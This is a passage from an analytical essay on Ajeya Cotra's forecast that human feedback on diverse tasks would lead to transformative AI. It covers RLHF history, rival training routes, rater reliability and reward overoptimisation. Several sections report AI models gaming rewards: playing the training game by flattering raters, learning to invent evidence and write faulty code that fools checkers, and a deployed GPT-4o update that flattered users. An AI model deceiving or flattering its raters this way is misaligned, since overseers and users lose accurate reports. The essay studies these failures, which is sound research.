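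Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues largely fixed this by mixing in updates that trained the model to predict its original pretraining text. They also used a reward model of only 6 billion weights for every version, partly because training one with 175 billion weights could be unstable. These were adjustments to a known method, but they show that it needed extra engineering to scale.

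Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a well-chosen prompt. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with largely the same method later in 2022.

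Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic worked with models of up to 52 billion weights in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their crowdworkers held open-ended text conversations with a model, which offered two replies at every turn. In conversations about helpfulness, the workers picked the better reply. In separate conversations about safety, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the worse one. The researchers did not train the models to imitate written demonstrations, and went almost directly from pretraining to RLHF. They updated the models roughly every week and returned them to the crowdworkers for new comparisons.

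Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned that this might not reflect performance on real tasks. Their results on mixed training are more relevant to Cotra's recipe, which called for one model to learn many skills. RLHF on conversations improved the programming scores of models that had already trained on code, and adding summarising to the training did not make models worse at either summarising or conversation. RLHF also improved the largest models' scores on standard language tests but lowered those of small models.

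Combining goals required data on each. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Reward models trained on both kinds of data could judge both.

Bai and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one model and scored its replies with both. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust to this optimisation. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic later replaced human judgments of harmlessness with AI feedback but still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

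### From these systems to Alex

WebGPT and InstructGPT had each already combined pretraining, imitation and human feedback, so Cotra was right that the main algorithms existed. Automatic rewards would not have required a different algorithm, because reinforcement learning can use a numerical reward from any source. Christiano and colleagues, for example, used the same reinforcement learning methods with learned rewards and with game scores. But none of these runs trained one model on a mixture of human ratings, game scores and software tests, as Cotra expected Magma to do.

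Cotra's claim that the recipe needed "very little innovation" is weakest for long episodes. WebGPT took at most 100 actions, while Cotra allowed many millions of timesteps for a research task. Those counts overstate the gap somewhat, because one WebGPT command can do the work of many keystrokes. Still, no system described here could remember its decisions across a whole research project. Cotra treated the network's design as separate from the training techniques, but if long episodes required a new kind of memory, the work would take more innovation than she claimed.

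Training on real results, such as whether a model's advice made money or its hypothesis survived an experiment, was also untested in these language systems. InstructGPT learned from customers' requests, and Anthropic gave its crowdworkers updated models every week, but in both cases the reward was based on paid raters' judgments. Cotra's recipe thus extended known algorithms to more raters, harder and more varied work, much longer episodes, and a wider mix of rewards.

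| System | Raters | Tasks | One episode | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and Atari agents with human feedback, from Christiano and colleagues | Contractors with brief instructions; 30 minutes to 5 hours per experiment | Eight robot tasks and seven games, with a separate agent for each | Continuous play; raters judged clips of 1–2 seconds | Reward model |
| Atari agents used for comparison, from Christiano and colleagues | None | Seven games, with a separate agent for each | Continuous play | The game's score |
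| AlphaStar | None; it imitated human play first | StarCraft | One match | The game |
| Summariser, from Stiennon and colleagues | Trained freelancers and labelling-company staff; thousands of hours | Summaries of Reddit posts | One summary of fewer than 48 tokens | Reward model |
| WebGPT, from Nakano and colleagues | 56 contractors, mostly with degrees | Questions, almost all from one Reddit forum | Up to 100 browsing actions and an answer | Reward model |
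| InstructGPT, from Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 screened contractors | Customers' writing requests, questions, chat and other text tasks | One reply | Reward model |
| Anthropic's assistant, from Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Open-ended text conversations, including attempts to provoke harm | One reply in a conversation | Reward model |
| Alex, as Cotra imagined it | A huge amount of hired labour, including expert judges | Software, mathematics, games, questions, business advice and research | Up to many millions of timesteps | Human judgment, games, automatic checks and other models; later, real-world results |

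## Why did forecasters think this route the easiest or likeliest?

In the title of her essay, Cotra called HFDT "the easiest path to transformative AI". The phrase could stand for any of three claims:

- HFDT is the easiest route to carry out. Of the routes that might work, it needs the least new technique.
- HFDT is the likeliest route if transformative AI comes early, for instance within ten years of 2022.
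- HFDT is the likeliest route overall, whenever transformative AI comes.

Cotra argued that human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) was the easiest route to transformative AI. She was more guarded about early arrival, calling HFDT "a salient guess for how it might be trained" if transformative AI came in the next few years. She did not think it the likeliest route overall, because she expected slower progress and more division of labour between models. She took the recipe seriously because it used familiar techniques, it produced models that companies could sell, and people in the industry seemed to believe in it. She also thought that an early arrival would leave little time to invent anything else.

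### Familiar techniques

Cotra called this route "easy" only in the sense that engineers would not have to learn how to do anything fundamentally new. The project would still be enormous and difficult, even for a team with unlimited money, because the team would have to invent and score a huge number of tasks.

Cotra's thought experiment assumes the team starts with a network that has "the appropriate architecture", so it leaves out the work of giving a model enough memory for a research project. She also acknowledged that the recipe could run into optimisation difficulties, in which training fails to find good weights even though they exist.

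An easy route is likely only if developers choose it and it works. Cotra thought that if anyone could build enormously powerful AI, somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race to do it, and everyone else would feel at least some pressure to get there first. Developers in a hurry have good reason to use the methods their staff already know. Cotra also called baseline HFDT "plausibly sufficient" for transformative AI, but did not argue the point further.

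She also made her guess conditional on no "unknown unknowns" emerging and on AI researchers seeing no particular reason to do something significantly more difficult. Her essay was an attempt to give them such a reason. In the appendices on Cold Takes, she wrote that if people avoided a takeover, it would probably be because they had become worried enough about scaling up baseline HFDT to switch to another strategy. Her forecast was therefore about what developers would do if nobody persuaded them otherwise. If companies later trained their models differently for safety reasons, that would not show that she had misjudged which route was easiest.

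### Models that companies could sell

A company cannot sell a model that insults its customers, encourages self-harm or deletes a codebase while trying to be useful. Cotra called such failures crucial bottlenecks for making a model "commercially and politically viable". She thought HFDT would probably fix them when combined with obvious safety measures, which were broadly the ones companies already used on their products.

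The recipe has an economic advantage over any route that earns money only at the end. A company that trains a chat assistant on human judgments can sell it, use the income to hire more raters, and move on to harder tasks with the same staff and software.

People disagreed about how much human feedback contributed to sales, even after OpenAI's ChatGPT became a success. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay on LessWrong, argued that RLHF was not very important to companies' earnings at the time, because imitation training worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. One reader objected that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The reader guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra investment of about $10 billion would have, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft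 and raising OpenAI's valuation.

The objection gives RLHF too much credit. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, to imitate sample answers before it began reinforcement learning, so a comparison with plain GPT-3 cannot show how much each method contributed. Experiments at the time gave mixed evidence on the value of reinforcement learning. Raters preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to those of a much larger model trained only to imitate, but the best version of WebGPT used no reinforcement learning.

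Even if RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's appeal, the commercial argument covers only part of the recipe. Companies have a reason to train on human judgments of short replies, which customers pay for, but much less reason to pay for episodes that last millions of timesteps or to put every skill into one model. A business that wants its invoices checked may prefer a small, cheap model that does only that. Cotra's own mainline picture, in which many models improve through years of use, fits the commercial incentives at least as well as the story of Alex.

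### What people in the industry were said to believe

Cotra wrote that she knew of "increasingly many executives and ML researchers at AI companies" who believed something like HFDT could work soon. She had the impression from informal conversations that many machine-learning researchers would bet on it working broadly as she described. She added that several major AI companies were trying to scale up models trained with something like it.

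The claim about what companies were doing is easier to check. By mid-2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published papers on language models trained with human feedback, and both had tried increasingly large models. Those papers do not show that either company planned to go as far as autonomous research.

The statement about beliefs is harder to assess. Cotra gave no names or numbers, and "many" could mean most of the people she asked or a vocal minority. She was a grantmaker interested in AI risk, and she was talking to the people someone in that position was likely to meet. She cited no survey that asked researchers which training method they expected to lead to transformative AI. Her report is useful as testimony from someone who knew the companies well, but it cannot show how common the belief was in the field.

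If several large firms invest in human feedback, someone will probably try the recipe at full scale, whether or not the firms are right about it. Their investment is weaker evidence that the attempt will succeed, because firms naturally invest in techniques their staff already know.

### Early arrival

Cotra put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%, and she often pictured the story of Alex taking place in the late 2020s. She wrote that the story implicitly assumed a faster arrival, and a sharper jump in capability, than her median view. The earlier transformative AI arrived, the less time researchers would have to invent, test and scale up another method, and the more its training would have to resemble that of 2022.

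This is probably the best of her arguments, but a method that nobody had thought of in 2022 could plausibly have been in wide use before 2032. Transformers were only five years old in 2022, and in the same five years RLHF had gone from teaching a simulated robot to do backflips to training a model for OpenAI's customers.

The argument favours other existing methods as well as HFDT. Developers had trained game-playing programs on automatic rewards for longer than they had used human feedback, and they already knew how to build specialised models. The argument alone therefore doesn't show that HFDT is likelier than these alternatives in an early scenario. Cotra's point about timing is that a given route is more likely to be HFDT-like in 2027 than in 2047, which does not imply that HFDT is likelier than its rivals in either year.

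HFDT could be the most likely route if transformative AI arrives early and still not be the most likely overall. To illustrate, suppose that transformative AI will arrive at some point, with a 10% chance that it comes by 2032 and a 90% chance that it comes later. These figures and those in the table are invented, not estimates by Cotra or anyone else.

| Route (all probabilities invented) | If it comes by 2032 | If it comes later | Overall |
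|---|---|---|---|
| HFDT | 60% | 15% | 19.5% |
| Many specialised models that keep learning from use | 20% | 50% | 47% |
| Any other route, including methods unknown in 2022 | 20% | 35% | 33.5% |

The overall figure for HFDT is the average of its two chances, weighted by the chance of each date:

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.195

If transformative AI arrives early, HFDT is three times as likely as specialised models. Overall it is less than half as likely, because later arrival is more probable and specialised models are likelier in that case. If p is the probability of early arrival, the overall probability is 0.15 + 0.45p for HFDT and 0.50 − 0.30p for specialised models, so HFDT is likelier only if p is above about 47%.

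Cotra put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at no less than 5%, but did not say how much higher her actual estimate was. If it were exactly 5%, the chance of an early, Alex-like system would be only 5% even if an early system were certain to come from HFDT. She gave no probability that HFDT would be the route, early or late.

She also studied the scenario because it was simpler to explain than her mainline picture and because it frightened her more, since a fast arrival would leave less time to develop safer training methods or experiment on weaker models first. Those reasons can justify studying a scenario that isn't the most probable one, but readers who see it repeatedly in the literature may come to treat it as a forecast.

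### How the assumption spread

The recipe soon appeared as a premise in other people's work. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, published on 29 August, used it for what he called a nearcast, which tackles questions about transformative AI by assuming that the key events happen very soon, or in a world much like today's. He imagined that Magma had good reason to think it could use HFDT to build transformative AI within a year. The company would then have six months to two years to prepare safety measures before there was much chance that a competitor deployed a similar system.

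Karnofsky called HFDT the "default straight-line path" to transformative AI. He also said he wrote in the present tense for convenience and did not mean to imply confidence. A nearcast has to start from the methods available at the time, so choosing HFDT as the premise was almost automatic. The choice is not evidence that HFDT would work, or that transformative AI would come soon enough for the premise to apply.

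Karnofsky's agreement with Cotra was not independent either. He was her manager, and he based his piece heavily on conversations with her, Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. In her own essay, Cotra named Christiano as the person who had most influenced her views on alignment. The two pieces came out of discussions among the same few people, so they are not two separate judgments that the recipe was likely.

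Karnofsky described the training more loosely than Cotra had. In his version, an AI system receives positive reinforcement for whatever looks like good behaviour to a "supervisor", meaning any human-controlled system that ultimately assigns the reinforcement. The supervisor may combine human judgment with automatic scoring. For example, an AI might write a program that someone had described in ordinary language, and tests and human judges would then check whether the code was readable, did what the person wanted and had no unwanted effects.

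Karnofsky's description is looser than Cotra's definition, which matters in borderline cases. If a company wrote a large set of automatic tests, rewarded a model for passing them and never asked a person to read the results, it could arguably claim to fit Karnofsky's description, because a human-controlled system assigns the reward. It would not fit Cotra's definition, which excludes fully automatic reward.

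For general readers, he dropped the technical name. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* argues that disaster is likely by default "if today's AI development methods lead directly to powerful enough AI systems". This wording is easier to understand, but "today's" methods change from year to year, while HFDT keeps Cotra's definition.

Other researchers used the recipe as a standard of comparison. In one online discussion, a reader found it hard to picture what training an AI to behave well would involve, and wondered whether it might mean recording a chief executive's keystrokes or asking people to rate an AI's plans for safety and common sense. A researcher replied that this was hard to predict, especially if transformative AI was a long way off, but guessed that something similar to HFDT would be the unaligned benchmark, meaning the powerful but unsafe system that a developer would build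 if it ignored the risk. Safer methods would have to compete with that benchmark, and might have to look much like it to keep up.

This use of the recipe was more modest than a forecast. A safety researcher can measure a new technique against HFDT without believing that anyone will reach transformative AI that way, as long as HFDT is roughly what a careless competitor would try. Two writers who extended Karnofsky's nearcast also kept its premise while doubting its realism. They warned that any single such story was unlikely to match reality and that people would take these stories too seriously. They listed the probability of the nearcast's assumptions among the questions that still needed study.

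### The rival routes

#### Many specialised models

Eric Drexler had proposed a future he called Comprehensive AI Services, in which many separate systems do the work that Alex does alone. As Cotra described it, developers would build different models for different kinds of research or different parts of one project, each with its own architecture and training. Planning ability would be spread across many models, none of which could plan well outside a narrow field.

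In the harvest job, one model might clean the records, another choose the statistical method and another write the program, while a person or some simple software passed the work along. Each model would have a narrow task whose output a person could check. No single model would understand the whole project, which was much of the appeal for people worried about takeover. But someone has to divide up the work in advance, and mistakes can go unnoticed between tasks. If the cleaning model deletes every zero without recording why, the data passed to the statistical model won't show that storms destroyed those plots.

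The argument for a single model is that broad training helps. Cotra expected varied pretraining to give a model general understanding, which specialists trained from scratch on narrow data would lack.

In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel raised a related doubt about whether one system would be decisive. He suggested that the first AI able to do everything a person can do may already outperform people at most tasks. Many other very competent systems, some broad and some narrow, may exist by then, and extremely transformative systems may have come earlier. If so, no single model like Alex would bring about the transformation.

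The two pictures overlap. Copies of Alex also specialise once Magma has deployed them. A company could pretrain one broad model, adapt it into a hundred specialists and have them work together, and the result would partly match both Cotra's and Drexler's descriptions. Cotra and Drexler disagree mainly about how much general planning ability each model needs before it specialises.

#### Fully automatic rewards

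Automatic rewards need no raters, so they are at least as easy to use as HFDT in fields where a program can recognise a good result. HFDT's use of familiar techniques doesn't distinguish it from automatic rewards, since reinforcement learning on game scores is older than training on human feedback.

HFDT could be used for more kinds of work. Nobody had an automatic measure of a good research question, and even a standard formula for judging summaries had matched raters' preferences little better than chance. Cotra made a similar division between fields in the appendices on Cold Takes, when she discussed whether a model could prove to people that its work was sound. She wrote that proofs and demonstrations are unusually easy to produce and decisive in mathematics and physics, but not in policy, economics, sociology or parts of biology.

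Her division suggests that a company could make a lot of progress in mathematics and programming without human judgment but would need it for most other work. Safety gave companies another reason to keep people involved. But a company racing its competitors can ignore researchers' worries about automatic rewards, and automatic scoring is faster and cheaper.

#### Supervising the process

In process-based training, which the research organisation Ought promoted in 2022, people reward a model for how it does its work. In Karnofsky's description, people reward the model when they approve of its plans, and rarely or never for its results.

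In one of Karnofsky's examples, someone asks an AI for a solar panel more than twice as cost-efficient as the best existing one. The AI could return software that nobody can read, along with step-by-step instructions for factory workers. If asked why the instructions would work, it would say only that its earlier ones had. People would build the panel, find that it performs well and reward the AI. Alternatively, the AI could explain the engineering principles so thoroughly that a team could work out the rest for itself. Karnofsky used the example to explain what he meant by a legible system, and he linked legibility to process-based training because people can approve a plan only if they can understand it.

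He listed process-based systems among "limited" AI systems, which he expected to be less useful and less dangerous than Magma's best ones. Process-based systems are limited by what their raters can understand. If a model proposes an excellent plan that the raters don't understand, they can't tell it from a bad one, so the model isn't rewarded for it. Training on results would reward the same plan as soon as the panel worked.

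Process-based training would be about as easy to carry out as HFDT, since it uses the same kind of model, raters and algorithms and changes only what the raters score. It could also be quicker, because nobody has to wait for the panel to be built. Peter McCluskey similarly objected that a company in a race would prefer to train on near-term results. Forecasters who expected HFDT to win were therefore betting that companies would accept the delay and danger of training on outcomes to get the extra ability it brings.

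Debate and amplification, methods for strengthening human judges, faced a similar disadvantage. The appendices on Cold Takes raise the possibility that a model can acquire knowledge much more easily than it can explain or justify that knowledge to people. If so, a method that requires explanations will always take more work than one that does not.

### The dissent of 2022

A doctoral student in machine learning at Cambridge disagreed most sharply, in an exchange under a copy of Cotra's essay. The student put the chance that baseline HFDT would produce an AI able to do science on its own at approximately zero, and believed most machine-learning researchers would agree.

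The student went through the steps of research that Karnofsky had once listed and picked out those that seemed to need major breakthroughs. An autonomous researcher has to come up with hypotheses, think of experiments, judge which are worth doing, choose between hypotheses once the results are in, and judge the finished paper. At each of these steps, people find it hard to give good feedback, rewards are rare, and an episode may be extremely long. RLHF had worked well where episodes were short and feedback was accurate and frequent. The student cited an experiment in which performance fell as soon as feedback became sparse. On this view, HFDT could automate parts of science, such as drafting papers or running a robot in a controlled laboratory, but it would remain a research assistant.

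The weakest point in Cotra's case is that the published successes involved short tasks, as the objection holds, but this does not justify a probability near zero. Another reader pointed out that someone could have made a very similar argument about language models when the transformer appeared, and that the models had since learned many of the tasks in question. In a separate reply, a reader noted that some fields may avoid the problem. In mathematics, for example, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

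The student replied that, by the same reasoning as the comparison with transformers, no field would ever need a breakthrough. The student added that the original transformer paper had already shown a larger model doing much better than a smaller one, whereas the early work on RLHF offered no equally obvious way to overcome rare rewards and long episodes. Evidence from 2022 partly supports this reply. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF helped large models more than small ones, so scale did matter, but each of their episodes was a single turn in a conversation. The critic who had brought up the transformer concluded that it was unclear whether fundamental breakthroughs were needed.

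The two sides also disagreed about what other researchers thought. One participant, who worked at OpenAI, had never knowingly met a machine-learning researcher with the student's view, but admitted that the people around them were selected against it. The student had talked to academics and to some people at DeepMind and Google Brain, and said that the vast majority expected many missing pieces. OpenAI's difference didn't surprise the student, because a company that has bet heavily on one approach attracts people who believe in it. Similar selection could have skewed the student's own impression and the one Cotra formed from informal conversations.

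The student cited surveys about when human-level AI would arrive, which didn't cover how developers would train it. The student argued that if HFDT works, transformative AI will probably come within ten years. Most researchers in the surveys expected human-level AI to take longer than that, so the student inferred that most of them must doubt that HFDT works.

With the table's invented figures, if the chance of early arrival drops from 10% to 1%, the overall chance of HFDT falls only from 19.5% to about 15.5%, because most of it came from the later case. To conclude that HFDT almost certainly fails, a person must also believe that it succeeds early or not at all. But Cotra wrote that the model the recipe requires might be far too large for anyone to afford "anytime soon", in which case the recipe could work decades later, when computing had become cheap enough.

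## How good did the human raters have to be?

The Cambridge student who gave HFDT almost no chance of producing an AI scientist doubted that people could give good feedback on most steps of research. The argument in Cotra's essay depends on raters being right often enough to teach a model real skill, but wrong in ways the model can predict, so that honesty does not always earn the most reward. Raters might instead be too easily confused to teach research at all, or so careful that deceit never earns more reward than honesty.

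A simple formula for a rater's score separates the two conditions:

sᵢ(a) = q(a) + b(a) + εᵢ(a)

Here sᵢ(a) is the score that rater i gives answer a, and q(a) is the answer's true quality. Bias that all the raters share, such as a liking for flattery, is b(a), and εᵢ(a) is random noise that differs from rater to rater and averages out to zero. If n raters score the same answer, their average score is q(a) + b(a) plus the average of their noise. If one rater's noise has a typical size (standard deviation) of σ, the noise in the average has a typical size of σ/√n. Averaging a hundred raters therefore cuts the noise to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged.

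Suppose someone asks a model whether a business plan is sound. An accurate answer, which points out a serious flaw, has a quality of 1.0 and gains nothing from bias. A flattering answer has a quality of 0.6 but gains 0.5 from bias, so raters give it 1.1 on average. The table shows how often the accurate answer gets the higher average score if the noise follows a bell curve with σ = 0.5.

| Number of raters | Accurate answer wins, if raters have no shared bias | Accurate answer wins, if flattery gains 0.5 |
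|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 44% |
| 25 | 99.8% | 24% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 8% |

Without shared bias, more raters soon make the right order almost certain. With it, more raters make the wrong order almost certain.

Developers rarely pay many people to score the same answer, but a reward model does something similar to averaging many people's scores, because it learns from thousands of comparisons by different people. Preferences that appear in most of the comparisons become part of the predicted reward, and those that appear in only a few have little effect. One person's fondness for jokes is noise among a thousand raters but can have a lasting effect on the reward when there are only twenty. At one stage of Anthropic's work, Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data.

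The formula also assumes that everyone agrees on what quality is. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) includes two contrasting views of what raters are for. On the "extension" view, they apply the developer's judgment to more cases than the developer could handle, so a rater who disagrees with the developer is mistaken. On the "evidence" view, they provide independent evidence about what is helpful or harmful, so the same disagreement may be informative. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, which is closer to the evidence view.

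### How often raters agreed

Researchers usually checked their raters by measuring how often two people made the same choice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early attempt to apply the method to language, researchers and paid labelers often disagreed about which of four texts was best. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), compared with the 25% expected by chance.

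Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labelers on a shared set of summaries, dismissed the labelers who performed worst, and held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements. Some later projects put in less effort, and others more. *Safe RLHF* (2023) tested whether crowdworkers agree more when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. In every row of the table after the first, the raters chose between two answers or ranked several, and chance agreement on a pair is 50%.

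| Project | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers and labelers, four options | 38% on summaries, 44% on sentiment |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers and researchers, on one set of summaries | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another, on the same set | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers who supplied the training data | 72.6% |
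| Ouyang and colleagues | New labelers who had taken no screening test | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.7% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, separate judgments | 69.0% on helpfulness, 66.5% on safety |

Agreement is lower than accuracy when raters make independent mistakes. If two people each pick the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², since both can be right or both wrong. An agreement rate of 72% implies that each is right about 83% of the time, and a rate of 63% implies about 75%.

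Data from Stiennon and colleagues can test this calculation. Their labelers agreed with researchers 72% of the time on some of the training comparisons, and the majority choice of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. If labelers and researchers were each right 83% of the time and erred independently, the formula predicts a rise from 72% to about 78%. The labelers' disagreements therefore look much like independent random errors.

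The same test cannot detect a bias that labelers and researchers share. If both groups favour long summaries, they will agree more often, and the estimate of 83% will be too high. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) proposes a more direct check, which is to compare the number of words in each summary with its ratings. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cautions that if a developer keeps only the comparisons with high agreement, those that remain may teach superficial features.

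Noisy labels were good enough for teaching skill. Stiennon and colleagues found that including low-confidence labels improved their reward model, and that excluding workers with poor agreement did not help. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 0.4. Bai and colleagues had the poorest agreement of the three large projects in 2020–2022, but crowdworkers still preferred their assistant's responses to those of professional writers.

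However, these projects chose work that raters could judge. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, so they tried to pick tasks that were "as intuitive and familiar as possible", whereas frontier research is neither intuitive nor familiar.

### Playing the training game

Cotra expected a model capable of research to understand its raters about as well as the engineers who hired them do, much as a literature student knows how a professor's political views affect grades. A model that plays the training game does whatever scores best, even when it knows that its trainers want something else. It would answer accurately wherever accuracy scored best, but it would flatter in the business-plan example, where flattery scores 1.1 and honesty 1.0. Honesty can at best match this strategy's score, and only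 if training contains no situation in which the model can tell that deceit would score higher.

The argument is about which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not find that behaviour. Some people suggested to Cotra that training might favour honesty, even at a slightly lower reward, because it is an especially simple or natural strategy. She did not find their arguments convincing. She thought it was risky to bet that training would be powerful enough to produce an AI scientist and yet miss the highest-reward behaviour in just the way that suited its developers.

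She also considered shrinking the bias by using better-informed raters. The appendices on Cold Takes describe a version in which the model talks to third graders while sixth graders judge its honesty, then to sixth graders while ninth graders judge, and so on. The model might learn that someone who knows better is always checking. Cotra replied that the sequence has to stop somewhere, and the model could work out who the best available raters are and tailor every answer to them. If the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s, even its brightest scholars would have marked down an honest account of the Earth's orbit.

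Requiring the model to justify its answers helps less in fields such as economics or policy, where proofs are rarely decisive and a persuasive argument can be wrong. Raters may also be mistaken about what counts as a good argument. In Cotra's example, the Church would have treated scripture or a papal declaration as decisive, so requiring a justification that satisfied the Church would not have made the answer more accurate.

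With a wider mix of raters, mistakes that vary between groups, such as political prejudices, become noise that averaging can reduce. Cotra accepted that a model unsure of who was rating it might often behave more honestly. But it could still pick up clues about the rater, and some preferences, such as a liking for flattery, are nearly universal. She also worried that varied and tricky situations would give the model more practice at planning, which might make it better at finding deceptions that still worked.

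Cotra based these replies on reasoning because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to test them. Later experiments have tested the narrower claim that training on human approval can raise approval without raising quality.

### Optimising against a reward model

Earlier experiments with summaries had shown that quality falls if a language model is trained too hard to score well on a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), OpenAI researchers measured this effect. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on the labels, trained a language model to score well on each one, and scored its answers with the gold model.

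They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of drift used in RLHF's penalty term. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score rises to about 1.36 at d ≈ 2.7, returns to its starting value of zero at d ≈ 7.4, and falls to about −1.5 by d = 10. In general the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β puts it further out. The researchers found that β shrank as the reward model grew. When they instead generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the formula was R(d) = d(α − βd), which also rises and then falls.

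Gao and colleagues showed why random noise alone does not explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score equals true quality X plus independent noise Z, both following bell curves with an average of zero. The expected quality of an answer with score x is then:

x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and noise vary equally, a gain of 1 in the score brings a gain of 0.5 in quality. The other half is noise, but quality never falls as the score rises. Measured quality did fall, so the reward models must have had another kind of error, which grew as the answers became less like those the models had learned from.

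More data reduced the damage, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not exploit the reward model more. That is mildly reassuring about larger models, but neither policy could understand its raters in Cotra's sense. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, with GPT-4's choices as the measure of quality.

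In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias worked out how much data it takes to improve a model. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the amount of drift allowed, they showed that the gain in quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. It also held with noisy labels. If drift is not the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Hiring more raters therefore brings steadily smaller returns, even when they have no bias.

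In both experiments the gold model defined quality, so its preferences could not be wrong. The experiments measure how much error the reward model adds to human judgment, but not errors in that judgment. A company training on real people's feedback faces both kinds of error, and would not see its raters' errors in their own scores.

### Models that learned to convince their raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested human judgment on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a hard puzzle, which could be checked with an average of 34 tests. They compared models of 7 billion weights before and after training them with ordinary RLHF.

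For the questions, they used reward models trained on human judgments, in one case from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between two models' answers. For programs, they had too few human judgments, so they imitated how people check code. Raters in their pilot used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward went to any program that passed the two simplest tests.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge 250 answers from each model. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced an answer.

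RLHF raised the share of answers that raters approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. The table shows how often raters accepted wrong answers to questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
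| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the share of answers that raters judged wrongly rose from 42.9% before RLHF to 58.5% after, which is worse than random guessing. Raters used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly more time than before on the programs, so they were not trying less hard. After training, the models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote.

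The study also gives a rough measure of the raters' shared bias. On the programs, two raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, while a rater's verdict had a correlation of 0.49 with the full set of tests. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, the correlation between their verdicts would have been only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). They probably agreed more than that because they all checked programs with a few simple tests. A model trained on their approval could learn to pass those tests, and a larger panel of similar raters would have approved the same faulty programs.

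Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. Those models became more accurate and misled raters far less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading answers. But the models were small, the program reward imitated human judgment, and raters had only three minutes to judge a long passage. The models did not need to know that they were deceiving anyone, so training can reward misleading answers before a model is able to play the training game.

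### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the product's main model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and several other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

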